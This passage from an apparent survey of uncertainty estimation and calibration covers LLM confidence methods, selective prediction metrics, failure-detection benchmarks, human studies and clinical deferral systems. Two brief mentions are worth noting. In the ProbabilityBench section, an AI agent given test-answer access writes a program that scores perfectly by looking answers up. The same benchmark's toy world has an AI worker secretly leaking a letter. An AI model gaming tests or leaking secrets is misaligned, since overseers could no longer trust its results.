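which is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, set c / (1 + c) equal to t, which gives

c = t / (1 − t).

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in a benchmark's instructions, so that a model can answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

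When OpenAI presented this work in September 2025, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table give the points per 100 questions under each rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

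Ordinary scoring puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The penalty helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. At a threshold of 75%, a model that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time would answer everything and lose 0.6 points per question on average. A single threshold also tests only whether the model's confidence is above or below that threshold. If an exam drew t at random between 0 and 1, gave 1 − t points for a right answer and took away t points for a wrong one, the average score would be

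(y − (p − y)²) / 2,

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. A range of thresholds therefore rewards calibrated confidence as well as right answers.

### Consistency and correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that most uncertainty estimation methods for language models measure how consistent a model is and can't detect an error that it repeats. They say semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, methods such as EigV do so implicitly, and P(True) tests whether an answer lies in a high-confidence region of the model's activations.

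Language models do make errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every answer was 2 or 3. The semantic entropy of ten such answers can't exceed 1 bit, although all ten are wrong.

A method can have a good average score and still miss many errors. For example, a method has an AUROC of 0.80 if it ranks 60% of errors below every right answer but can't distinguish the other 40% from right answers at all. Chen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure how many errors a method catches when it raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 right answers. They also point out that AUROC depends on who or what marks the answers. Some studies count an answer as right if it shares enough wording with a reference answer, and changing the required overlap can change which method scores best.

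Their experiment with Qwen2.5-32B on science questions shows how much the methods disagree. They measured the overlap between the questions that each method rated most uncertain. The table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of each method's most uncertain questions that the other method also rated most uncertain.

| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and EigV | 24% | 28% | 42% |
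| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| EigV and P(True) | 37% | 48% | 58% |
| Two random selections | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Semantic entropy and P(True) flag the same questions only a little more often than random selections would, so a developer's choice between them would largely change which answers people check. This result also counts against Chen and colleagues' claim that the methods are "philosophically identical". If they all measured the same consistency, they should flag many more of the same questions.

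The argument about P(True) is especially weak. Its evidence is a plot of the model's activations in which answers with high P(True) are separate from those with low P(True). The model computes P(True) from its activations, so some separation is unsurprising. A probe trained on marked answers would probably produce a similar plot, and Chen and colleagues don't classify probes as clustering.

#### Methods that don't cluster

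Chen and colleagues exempt token-level entropy, ensembles and supervised methods from their criticism. If clustering caused the other methods to miss repeated errors, the exempt methods should detect these errors, but two of the three don't.

Token-level entropy does not group answers by meaning. It is still low when a model gives high probability to every token of a false answer. Chen and colleagues left it out because it had performed poorly in earlier work on free text. In a more recent test of short factual answers, described below, it performed as well as semantic entropy.

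Disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble can reveal an error that only one of them makes, but not a false claim that they all learned from the same text.

Supervised methods learn from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Marked answers can also improve a clustering method. Suppose a developer marks 1,000 answers with a semantic entropy of 0 bits and finds that 850 are right. The developer can then replace "0 bits" with "85%", a calibrated probability for similar questions. That probability doesn't show which answers are wrong. A probe might identify them because it uses the model's activations instead of comparing sampled answers, but it will also fail if the activations look the same for right and wrong answers. Supervised methods can also use clustering, as Ulmer does to set the training targets for his separate model.

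The usefulness of an uncertainty score therefore depends less on clustering than on whether anyone has checked it against marked answers and whether it can distinguish correct answers from repeated errors.

Chen and colleagues consider the objection that an uncertainty estimate should reflect the model's belief, even if the belief is false. They reply that users need to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that a score that accurately reflects high confidence in an error does not protect them. This is reasonable for anyone who wants to filter answers, but a developer studying the model might want an estimate that reflects its false beliefs.

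Chen and colleagues recommend checking claims against outside sources, such as search engines or proof-checking software. They also suggest using each method's scores to build conformal prediction sets and comparing their sizes at equal coverage. If a score often ranks false answers above true ones, its sets have to be larger to include the truth.

### Questions with several right answers

Samples can also disagree when they are all correct. If a user asks for a desert animal and ten samples name five different desert animals twice each, the semantic entropy is 2.32 bits.

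Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report that current estimators work well on unambiguous questions but perform nearly at random on ambiguous ones. When a question has a single right answer, any spread in a well-trained model's answers suggests ignorance. But a model that splits its answers evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit whether both options are equally good or one is bad.

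To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed to know how the answers should be distributed. As *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes, their MAQA* data set estimates this from how often a question's keywords and each valid answer appear together in large collections of text. The estimate doesn't depend on any model, but it measures how often people write about an answer, which is a debatable substitute for how often a good model should give it.

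Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided this problem by writing three versions of each question. One version had a single right answer. Another had several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out information needed to answer, so the right response was to ask for clarification. After human annotators checked the questions, 539 sets of three remained.

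The researchers tested 16 methods on four open models and GPT-4.1, and used GPT-5 to mark the answers. They measured how much the remaining answers improved as each method withheld those it rated least certain. A score of 1 means the method withheld answers in the best possible order, and 0 means it did no better than a random order.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three versions |
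|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Token-level entropy | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Every method got worse when a question had several right answers or lacked information. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity between answers, was the best method on questions with one right answer but did worse than semantic entropy on the full mix of questions. The performance of stated confidence dropped the most. EigV, one of the two best methods in Ou and colleagues' comparison, scored 0.58 on questions with one right answer and ranked in the middle.

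These drops are smaller than the drop to near-random performance that Tomov and colleagues report. The studies used different questions, and Goloburda and colleagues measured how well each method filtered answers, while Tomov and colleagues compared models with a whole distribution of answers. In both studies, a method's performance on ordinary trivia questions was a poor guide to its performance on questions with several right answers.

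### Agents that can ask questions

Ambiguous questions also show the limits of dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Suppose a user asks "When did he become president?" without saying whom they mean. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because more training data of the same kind won't resolve it, but the user can resolve it by naming the person.

Kirchhof and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that language-model agents need other notions of uncertainty for this reason. An agent is a system that takes actions over several steps, such as searching the web or asking the user a question. The paper recommends studying what a user has left unspecified, how much a follow-up question would reduce uncertainty, and how to convey uncertainty in language instead of as a single number.

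An agent can't decide what to do from the entropy of its answers alone. Suppose its answers split evenly between two dates, an entropy of 1 bit. If the question could refer to either of two people, the agent should ask which one. If the question is clear but the model lacks the fact, asking the user probably won't help, and the agent should search for the answer or decline to give one. If both dates are valid answers, it can give either. To choose between these actions, the agent needs to estimate how its answers would change after a search or a reply from the user.

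This proposal is close to the decision-based definition of reducible uncertainty that Bickford Smith and colleagues advocate. Asking the user a question is one way of collecting data. The proposal has the same practical difficulty, because the agent must predict the effect of a reply it hasn't received. A model that doesn't detect an ambiguity has no basis for asking about it.

### One answer or the whole question

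A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A confidence of 70% may therefore mean that this answer has a 70% chance of being right, or that the model gets the question right on 70% of attempts. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "response calibration" for the match between confidence and correctness in the first sense, and "capability calibration" for the match in the second.

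If s is the confidence, μ is the share of attempts that are right, and C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

average of (s − C)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

If a model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts and its confidence is 0.7, its capability score is perfect, because (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0. Its average Brier score against individual answers is still 0.21, entirely because of the variation between attempts.

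The difference matters when a developer plans to sample several answers. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a model that is right 30% of the time has a 76% chance of success in four attempts. Yang and colleagues tested predictions of this chance on 500 mathematics problems. One predictor used the true correctness of a single sampled answer, and the other was a probe trained to estimate μ. The table gives their mean squared errors.

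| Model | Predictor | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Knows whether one answer is right | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Knows whether one answer is right | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

With 64 attempts, the probe's estimate, though imperfect, is a much better guide to whether any answer will be right than knowing whether the first one is, because a wrong first answer is only weak evidence about whether any of the other 63 will be right.

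The test favours capability calibration, because the chance of success in k attempts depends on μ by definition. Response calibration is more relevant to a patient who has received one answer from a medical chatbot and needs to know whether it is right. The target is also less new than Yang and colleagues suggest, since Kadavath and colleagues had already trained their P(IK) classifiers to predict the same quantity, the share of a model's sampled answers that are right.

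### Forecasts with known probabilities

Most of these tests compare a confidence score with whether an answer was right, so they can't show what the confidence should have been for a particular question. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing small worlds in which the right probability can be calculated exactly. It describes cases from these worlds in ordinary English and asks models to forecast the outcome.

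The three worlds concern whether a conference will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, and whether an AI worker has leaked a secret letter. In the last world, each report has a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, the worker hides the secret letter at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters. If the worker hid it, the letter at that position is certain to be among the m. If not, the chance of this is m/26. When the letter is among the m, Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of a leak of

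1 / (1 + m/26) = 26 / (26 + m).

For m = 8 this is 76.5%. When the letter is not among the m, the probability is zero. The models are not given the rule and must infer it from examples with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 examples each and tested them on 900 cases in each of three worlds. They scored each forecast by its divergence from the true probability, calculated as the forecast's expected log score minus the best possible score. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Eight of the 16 were decision models, which output a probability directly instead of writing text. These models often offered the best quality for their price, and more expensive models weren't consistently better.

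More examples didn't always help. On paper acceptance, the divergence of a decision model called Jev fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, but that of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna's result with 50 examples was worse than the divergence of about 0.36 that a forecaster would get by ignoring the descriptions and always giving the overall acceptance rate of 24%.

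The known probabilities also expose flaws in other evaluations. Dai and colleagues let AI agents write forecasting programs with access to the test answers. One program got every answer right by looking it up, but its decisions would be right only 96.1% of the time on newly drawn outcomes, compared with a best possible accuracy of 97.5%. In another test, even the true probabilities appeared to have some multicalibration error, because every sample of outcomes contains chance variation.

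ProbabilityBench tests forecasts of outcomes that the description leaves uncertain. It doesn't test whether a model can recognise that it is wrong about a historical date or a drug dose. The descriptions follow fixed templates, which allow exact probabilities to be calculated but make the descriptions much more regular than real loan files or paper reviews. The comparison leaves out the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

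## Matching an uncertainty estimate to a decision

Suppose the skin clinic uses a model's probabilities to decide which patients to refer for a biopsy. Each referral costs 1 unit, whatever the biopsy shows, and a miss (a malignant lesion that the clinic doesn't refer) costs more. If a lesion has probability p of being malignant, leaving it alone costs p × (cost of a miss) on average. The clinic should therefore refer the patient when

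p × (cost of a miss) > cost of a referral,

which is the same as p > (cost of a referral) / (cost of a miss). If a miss costs 10, the threshold is 10%. (The clinic in the earlier discussion of expected loss paid only for unnecessary biopsies, so its threshold was 1/11.)

The table gives the total cost for the 1,000 lesions under each of the three models.

| Cost of a miss | Refer above | Model A | Model B | Model C |
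|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 200 | 280 | 200 |
| 10 | 10% | 600 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

When a miss is 10 times as bad as a referral, Models A and B both lead the clinic to refer the group of 200 lesions for biopsy and leave the other 800, 40 of which are malignant. Counting each referral as 1, the total loss is 200 + 40 × 10 = 600 with either model, even though Model B gives a 60% probability of malignancy to the 200 lesions, of which only 30% are malignant. When a miss is only twice as bad as a referral, no lesions should be referred, but a clinic using Model B would still refer the 200. When a miss is 25 times as bad, all the lesions should be referred, but the clinic would leave out the 800 that Model B rates at 1%.

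Miscalibration matters only where it changes the action. Models A and B lead to different actions when the threshold is between 1% and 5% or between 30% and 60%, and to the same actions at all other thresholds. The size of the error is also a poor guide to the harm. Model B's 4-point error on the larger group costs the clinic 200 units when a miss costs 25, while its 30-point error on the smaller group costs 80 units when a miss costs 2.

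Resolution, too, matters only when it changes the action. Model C doesn't distinguish between lesions, but its loss is no higher than Model A's when the penalty for a miss is 2 or 25, because the clinic then treats all patients the same way with either model.

A clinic could do without calibration if the harm from each kind of error never changed. It could try several cutoffs on lesions with known biopsy results and keep the one that does the least harm. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that calibration is unnecessary for rules such as "pass a fifth of the cases to a doctor", which need only a good ranking. Calibrated probabilities are more useful when the harm from errors differs between patients or changes over time, because the clinic can calculate a new cutoff without collecting new labels.

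Calibration doesn't guarantee the best available decision either. Suppose a miss costs 15, so the threshold is 6.7%. Using Model A, the clinic refers 200 patients and misses 40 malignant lesions, at a total cost of 800. But in the earlier split by age, 9% of the older patients with an estimate of 5% had malignant lesions. Referring these 400 patients as well would lower the total to 660. The threshold rule makes the best use of Model A's estimates, but it can't account for the difference in risk by age because those estimates don't reflect it.

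### What each use requires

A cost threshold is only one use of an uncertainty estimate. Others need different properties, so they also need different tests.

| Use | What the estimate needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at a cost threshold | Probabilities that fall on the right side of the threshold | Total cost of the resulting decisions, or calibration near the threshold |
| Filtering errors | Higher scores for right answers than for wrong ones | Error rate at each answered share |
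| Flagging unfamiliar inputs | Scores that depend on how unusual the input is, not on how hard it is | AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar inputs |
| Choosing data to label | An estimate of how much a new label would improve predictions | Performance after retraining, compared with labelling random cases |
| Combining evidence | Calibrated probabilities and knowledge of how the sources depend on each other | Log score of the combined forecast |
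| Informing a person | Information that the person can understand and use | Quality of people's decisions in a controlled study |

Combining evidence requires unusually good calibration. In the earlier example of a specialist clinic, half of all lesions were malignant, and two independent models each gave a lesion an 80% probability of malignancy, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%, which matched the outcomes. If one model had overstated its 80% as 95%, the combined odds would have been 76 to 1, or 98.7%. A score that only ranks lesions correctly can't be used in this calculation.

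To choose which data to label, researchers often use BALD, the mutual information between a label and the model's parameters. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that BALD is best understood as a rough measure of how much one new label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. It is therefore useful but not ideal, since a label can greatly reduce that uncertainty without much improving the predictions someone needs.

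### Selective prediction

Selective prediction lets a model withhold its answer, or pass the case to a person, when its confidence score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the share of cases the model answers (the "coverage"). If the score tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, raising the threshold also reduces the error rate on those cases (the "risk"). The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

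The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate averaged over all the shares of cases a model could answer. Lower is better. The table gives the AURC for the three skin models. Each lesion is labelled malignant or benign, whichever has the larger probability, and tied cases are ordered at random. The last column gives a newer metric.

| | Error rate, answering 80% | Error rate, answering all | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
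|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 10% | 0.72 | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Model B | 5% | 18% | 0.85 | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Model C | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Model B has the best AUROC, but Model A ranks first on both area metrics because they count Model B's extra errors. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept that a metric should reflect both accuracy and ranking but argue that AURC combines the two badly.

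AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. The error rate at each point on the curve is the number of errors so far divided by the number of answers so far, so an error near the top of the ranking raises the rate sharply while there are few answers. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds 0.0075 to AURC and an error in 500th place adds 0.0007, about a tenth as much. As a result, AURC can improve even when both accuracy and ranking get worse.

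On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had better accuracy and a better AUROC for errors than another but a worse AURC, largely because of a few confident errors out of 446. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly reward a method for agreeing with mistakes in the data.

Their replacement is the area under the *generalised* risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It divides the number of answered errors by the number of all cases, including those that the model withheld. The result is the average share of cases that end in a silent failure, meaning a wrong answer that nobody checks. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. The metric also has a simple formula:

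AUGRC = (1 − AUROC for errors) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For Model A this is 0.278 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.030. Raising either accuracy or AUROC always improves the result. When Traub and colleagues rescored 13 methods with this metric, the top three changed on five of six data sets.

Any area under a curve averages over thresholds, including ones that a particular clinic would never use. A clinic whose doctors can check a fifth of its cases should look at the error rate when the model answers the other 80%, where Models A and B are equally good. Traub and colleagues agree that the ordinary error rate among answered cases is the right figure for a patient whose case the system has already accepted.

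The clinic must also choose the threshold before it sees the new cases. An algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv picks a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with a chosen probability. Jaeger and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with a target of 15%. The error rate stayed close to or below the target on new images similar to the training images, but the guarantee began to fail on corrupted images.

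*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) splits the gap between a model's actual risk-coverage curve and the ideal one into five sources of error, and concludes that calibration alone can't fix a bad ranking. For example, with two classes, temperature scaling leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged, so a model that answers the same share of cases as before also declines the same ones. Rabanser also shows that a dishonest operator could manipulate the scores while keeping the model's accuracy high, for instance to refuse service to some people under the pretence of uncertainty.

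### Jaeger and colleagues' comparison

Many papers on uncertainty open with the aim of catching a classifier's mistakes before they do harm. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that four research fields share this aim but test their methods in ways that make them impossible to compare.

- Misclassification detection uses AUROC for errors, usually on familiar data, so it can favour a method that causes extra errors, as with Model B.
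- Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a score separates familiar images from images of new classes. It doesn't check whether the classifier was right.
- Selective classification uses error rates at different answered shares, but mostly on familiar data.
- Predictive uncertainty research uses proper scoring rules, which mix ranking with calibration and work only for probabilities.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all four fields on the same test, using AURC as the metric. They used six image collections: wildlife photographs, tissue samples, everyday objects grouped into broad categories, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then varied the images. Some sets came from new cameras or a new hospital, or contained unfamiliar varieties of a familiar class, such as a new breed of ape. Others had one of 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The last group showed classes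 the network had never learned, so every answer was wrong.

The simplest score was the largest softmax probability. The others included the largest raw score before softmax, several measures based on Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image, and three methods that train a network to estimate its own confidence (ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor). The team tested these on convolutional networks. They also tested the softmax and dropout scores, along with the Mahalanobis method, on a vision transformer.

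The table gives part of the results for the convolutional networks, as AURC in per cent.

| Confidence score | Wildlife, familiar | Wildlife, new cameras | Tissue, familiar | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 32.1 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 31.8 |
| Largest raw score | 9.0 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 27.0 |
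| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 8.9 | 28.5 |
| DeepGamblers | 10.1 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 29.1 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 28.2 | 9.8 | 33.8 |

No method beat softmax in every test. ConfidNet was better on both sets of tissue samples but had more than twice softmax's AURC on wildlife. DeepGamblers was the best method on familiar tissue but did much worse than softmax on tissue from a new hospital. With the convolutional networks, softmax averaged over dropout usually beat plain softmax, although the paper's abstract calls a simple softmax baseline the best method overall. Dropout was much less dependable with the transformer. On tissue from a new hospital, it raised AURC from 6.3% to 30.4%, mainly because accuracy fell from 83% to 61%.

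Testing error detection separately can also hide a method's effect on accuracy, as ConfidNet's results show. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC for errors than dropout-averaged softmax (0.889 against 0.875), as its inventors had reported. But dropout had raised the network's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, which more than made up for the difference and gave dropout the lower, and therefore better, AURC (6.7% against 7.3%).

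Scores designed for unfamiliar inputs did well mainly on new classes. With the transformer, the Mahalanobis method had a worse AURC than softmax on familiar wildlife, 18.8% compared with 8.6%. Jaeger and colleagues write that the advantage of such scores mostly disappears when the new classes resemble the old ones. In their own ranking, however, the Mahalanobis method came first in three of the four tests of this kind with the transformer.

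They also found that many earlier comparisons had probably put softmax at a disadvantage. A very confident network may give its top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves many images tied. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened for 82% of images at the usual 32-bit precision, and AUROC for errors was 0.86. At 64-bit precision, the AUROC was 0.95.

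The comparison left out deep ensembles, and its convolutional networks were small even for 2022. It also relied on AURC, the metric that Traub and colleagues later criticised.

### Later tests and exceptions

Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark with a different metric, AUGRC, and again none of the methods consistently beat plain softmax, though dropout improved it in most settings. The two teams overlap and the experiments are nearly the same, so this isn't an independent replication. The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues is better evidence. Most methods in it also barely improved on an ordinary network at this task.

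*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also reports that careful evaluations have rarely found elaborate scores better than simple ones. It cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best everywhere.

However, softmax can fail badly on particular networks. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) found that many ImageNet classifiers had unusually poor confidence rankings for their accuracy. Rescaling each image's raw scores to a common size and using the largest as the confidence score corrected most of the problem. After this correction, a network's accuracy almost determined how well it did at selective prediction.

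Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report the most consistent improvement so far. They start from the observation that softmax confidence is a single number calculated from hundreds of internal features. In one vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 of the 768 possible directions leave the confidence unchanged. Their method works in four steps:

1. Take the network's internal features for an image and remove the 512 directions that vary most among correctly classified training images. Softmax already uses most of the information in these.
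2. In the directions that remain, measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the class that the network predicted.
3. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
4. Combine the two percentiles, with a weight fitted on ordinary images.

Shin and Kim found that the combined score matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests under shift, across five networks, as measured by a variant of AURC. With AUROC, the count was 379. The gains were largest on natural shifts and for networks whose softmax ranking was weak. They could be tiny when the ranking was already good, as with two versions of the same transformer, where AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

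This is a limited exception to the finding that nothing beats softmax, because the combined score relies mostly on softmax. Shin and Kim also confirm that distance scores designed for unfamiliar inputs, when used alone, are worse than softmax at finding errors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can be useless for finding errors. Suppose a clinic has 900 photographs from its old camera and 100 from a new one, and its model gets 10% of each group wrong. A detector that flags exactly the 100 new photographs has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It catches 10 of the 100 errors, the same number that flagging 100 photographs at random would catch on average, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

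Similar cases occur in practice. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested networks that outline organs and tumours in scans. The networks were less accurate on average when scans came from a different source, but they still outlined some of those scans well and failed on several familiar ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that failure detectors based on unfamiliar internal features gave very uneven results for robots, which can succeed at a task in a way that looks nothing like their training examples.

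The usual test for out-of-distribution detection makes the confusion worse. Scores do better on it if they rate every familiar image as safe, including those the classifier gets wrong. Someone also has to decide which images count as unfamiliar. That is easy for a house number shown to a network that sorts apes from bears, but much harder for a new breed of ape, which the network may well label correctly.

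*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) argues that the same methods also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs properly. A classifier learns only what distinguishes its own classes, so it can be confident about something it has never seen, like the cactus in the earlier cat-and-dog example, and unsure about a familiar but ambiguous image. Distance in the network's features isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either, because those features may leave out whatever makes the input unusual. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and estimates of epistemic uncertainty didn't remove the problem.

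Both criticisms seem right, and they lead to different advice. Someone who wants fewer wrong answers should test how well a score detects them. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adopts the broader task that Jaeger and colleagues proposed, in which a system should accept right answers on ordinary and altered images and reject all errors, including those on new classes. Someone who wants to find unfamiliar inputs, perhaps to discover a new disease or a broken camera, should test for that, and probably shouldn't rely on a classifier's confidence.

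### People who see the estimates

When a person makes the final decision, none of these metrics shows whether the estimate helped. People may ignore a good confidence score or trust a bad one, so researchers can find out only by running experiments with them.

In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from a model. Those who saw the model's confidence relied on it more when its confidence was high, as designers hope, but their predictions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggest that seeing the model's confidence improves accuracy only when people know something the model doesn't, because otherwise they can't improve on its answer even when they know it is doubtful.

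Prediction sets have had mixed results. Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial in which people labelled images or text. Those who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage. One likely reason is that the size of a conformal set varies, which gives people a hint of how hard each case is.

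*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Dongping Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with other displays, including the model's single best guess. On easy images, people shown conformal sets did no better than people shown the simpler displays, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on unfamiliar images, especially when the sets were small. The two studies are compatible, because a set that improves on a fixed list may still be less helpful than one good guess.

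In a later study, Cresswell and colleagues found that giving people prediction sets could also help some groups more than others, widening the differences in accuracy between them. Sets adjusted to have equal coverage in every group widened these differences further, while sets of similar size did less harm. A statistical guarantee that seems fair, such as equal coverage, may therefore lead to unfair results when people use the sets.

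Language models usually express uncertainty in words. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", people agreed with the system less often and answered correctly more often. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

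Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated accuracy less when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This suggests that a well-calibrated score inside the model is of little use if the text people read doesn't reflect it.

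Few developers of uncertainty methods run such studies. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic et al., 2025) reviewed 40 methods for language models and criticised researchers for testing them on questions unlike those users ask and for optimising metrics that may not predict whether users benefit. The argument fits the experiments above, in which an estimate's effect depended heavily on how people saw it and what they already knew.

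### Deferring to clinicians

A system can also select which cases to pass to a person. Passing on those with low confidence, the obvious rule, helps only if the person does better on them than the model. If a model gets 70% of its least confident cases right and a doctor gets 60% of them right, passing them to the doctor adds both errors and work.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, takes this into account. It needs the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. From these it learns the range of scores in which clinicians have been more reliable than the model. It then passes new cases in that range to clinicians and accepts the model's answer for the rest. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since CoDoC learns from the true diagnoses how reliable the model is at each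 score. It also doesn't need the scans or any change to the diagnostic model, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

On mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two clinicians, with the same rate of missed cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial systems tested, again without more missed cases, so even a rule that learns from outcomes doesn't help every model.

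These figures come from old records, and no clinician acted on CoDoC's advice. The calculation assumes that clinicians would read the cases passed to them just as they had before. They might be more careful if they knew that a system had flagged a case as difficult, or they might tire if every case were hard. A new scanner or new staff could also change the range in which clinicians do better, and CoDoC would then need fresh cases with known outcomes.

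Google released CoDoC's code and said the method needed further validation before clinical use, but no trial with live patients seems to have followed. CoDoC isn't unusual in lacking one. Traub and colleagues cite it and three other studies of breast screening to show the clinical promise of selective prediction, and the other three are all simulations or retrospective analyses, according to their titles.

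The closest evidence from live screening is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to see. One radiologist instead of two read the low-risk mammograms. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and that radiologists found 29% more cancers in that group. The result supports using a model's score to decide how much attention a scan receives. The trial didn't test CoDoC's approach of accepting some of the model's answers with no human reader, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

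## How papers and standards connect uncertainty to safety and trust

Engineers who want to show that a system is safe often write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An uncertainty estimate can be part of one, but it prevents no harm until a person or a machine acts on it. A complete argument from uncertainty to safety needs six things:

1. A named hazard, such as a shuttle bus hitting a cyclist that its cameras have missed.
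2. A decision point at which a different action could still prevent the harm.
3. An estimate that someone has tested under the conditions of use, including bad weather and unfamiliar objects.
4. A threshold for how much uncertainty triggers the action.
5. A safe action that the system or a person can complete in time.
6. An account of the risk that remains, including harm from false alarms.

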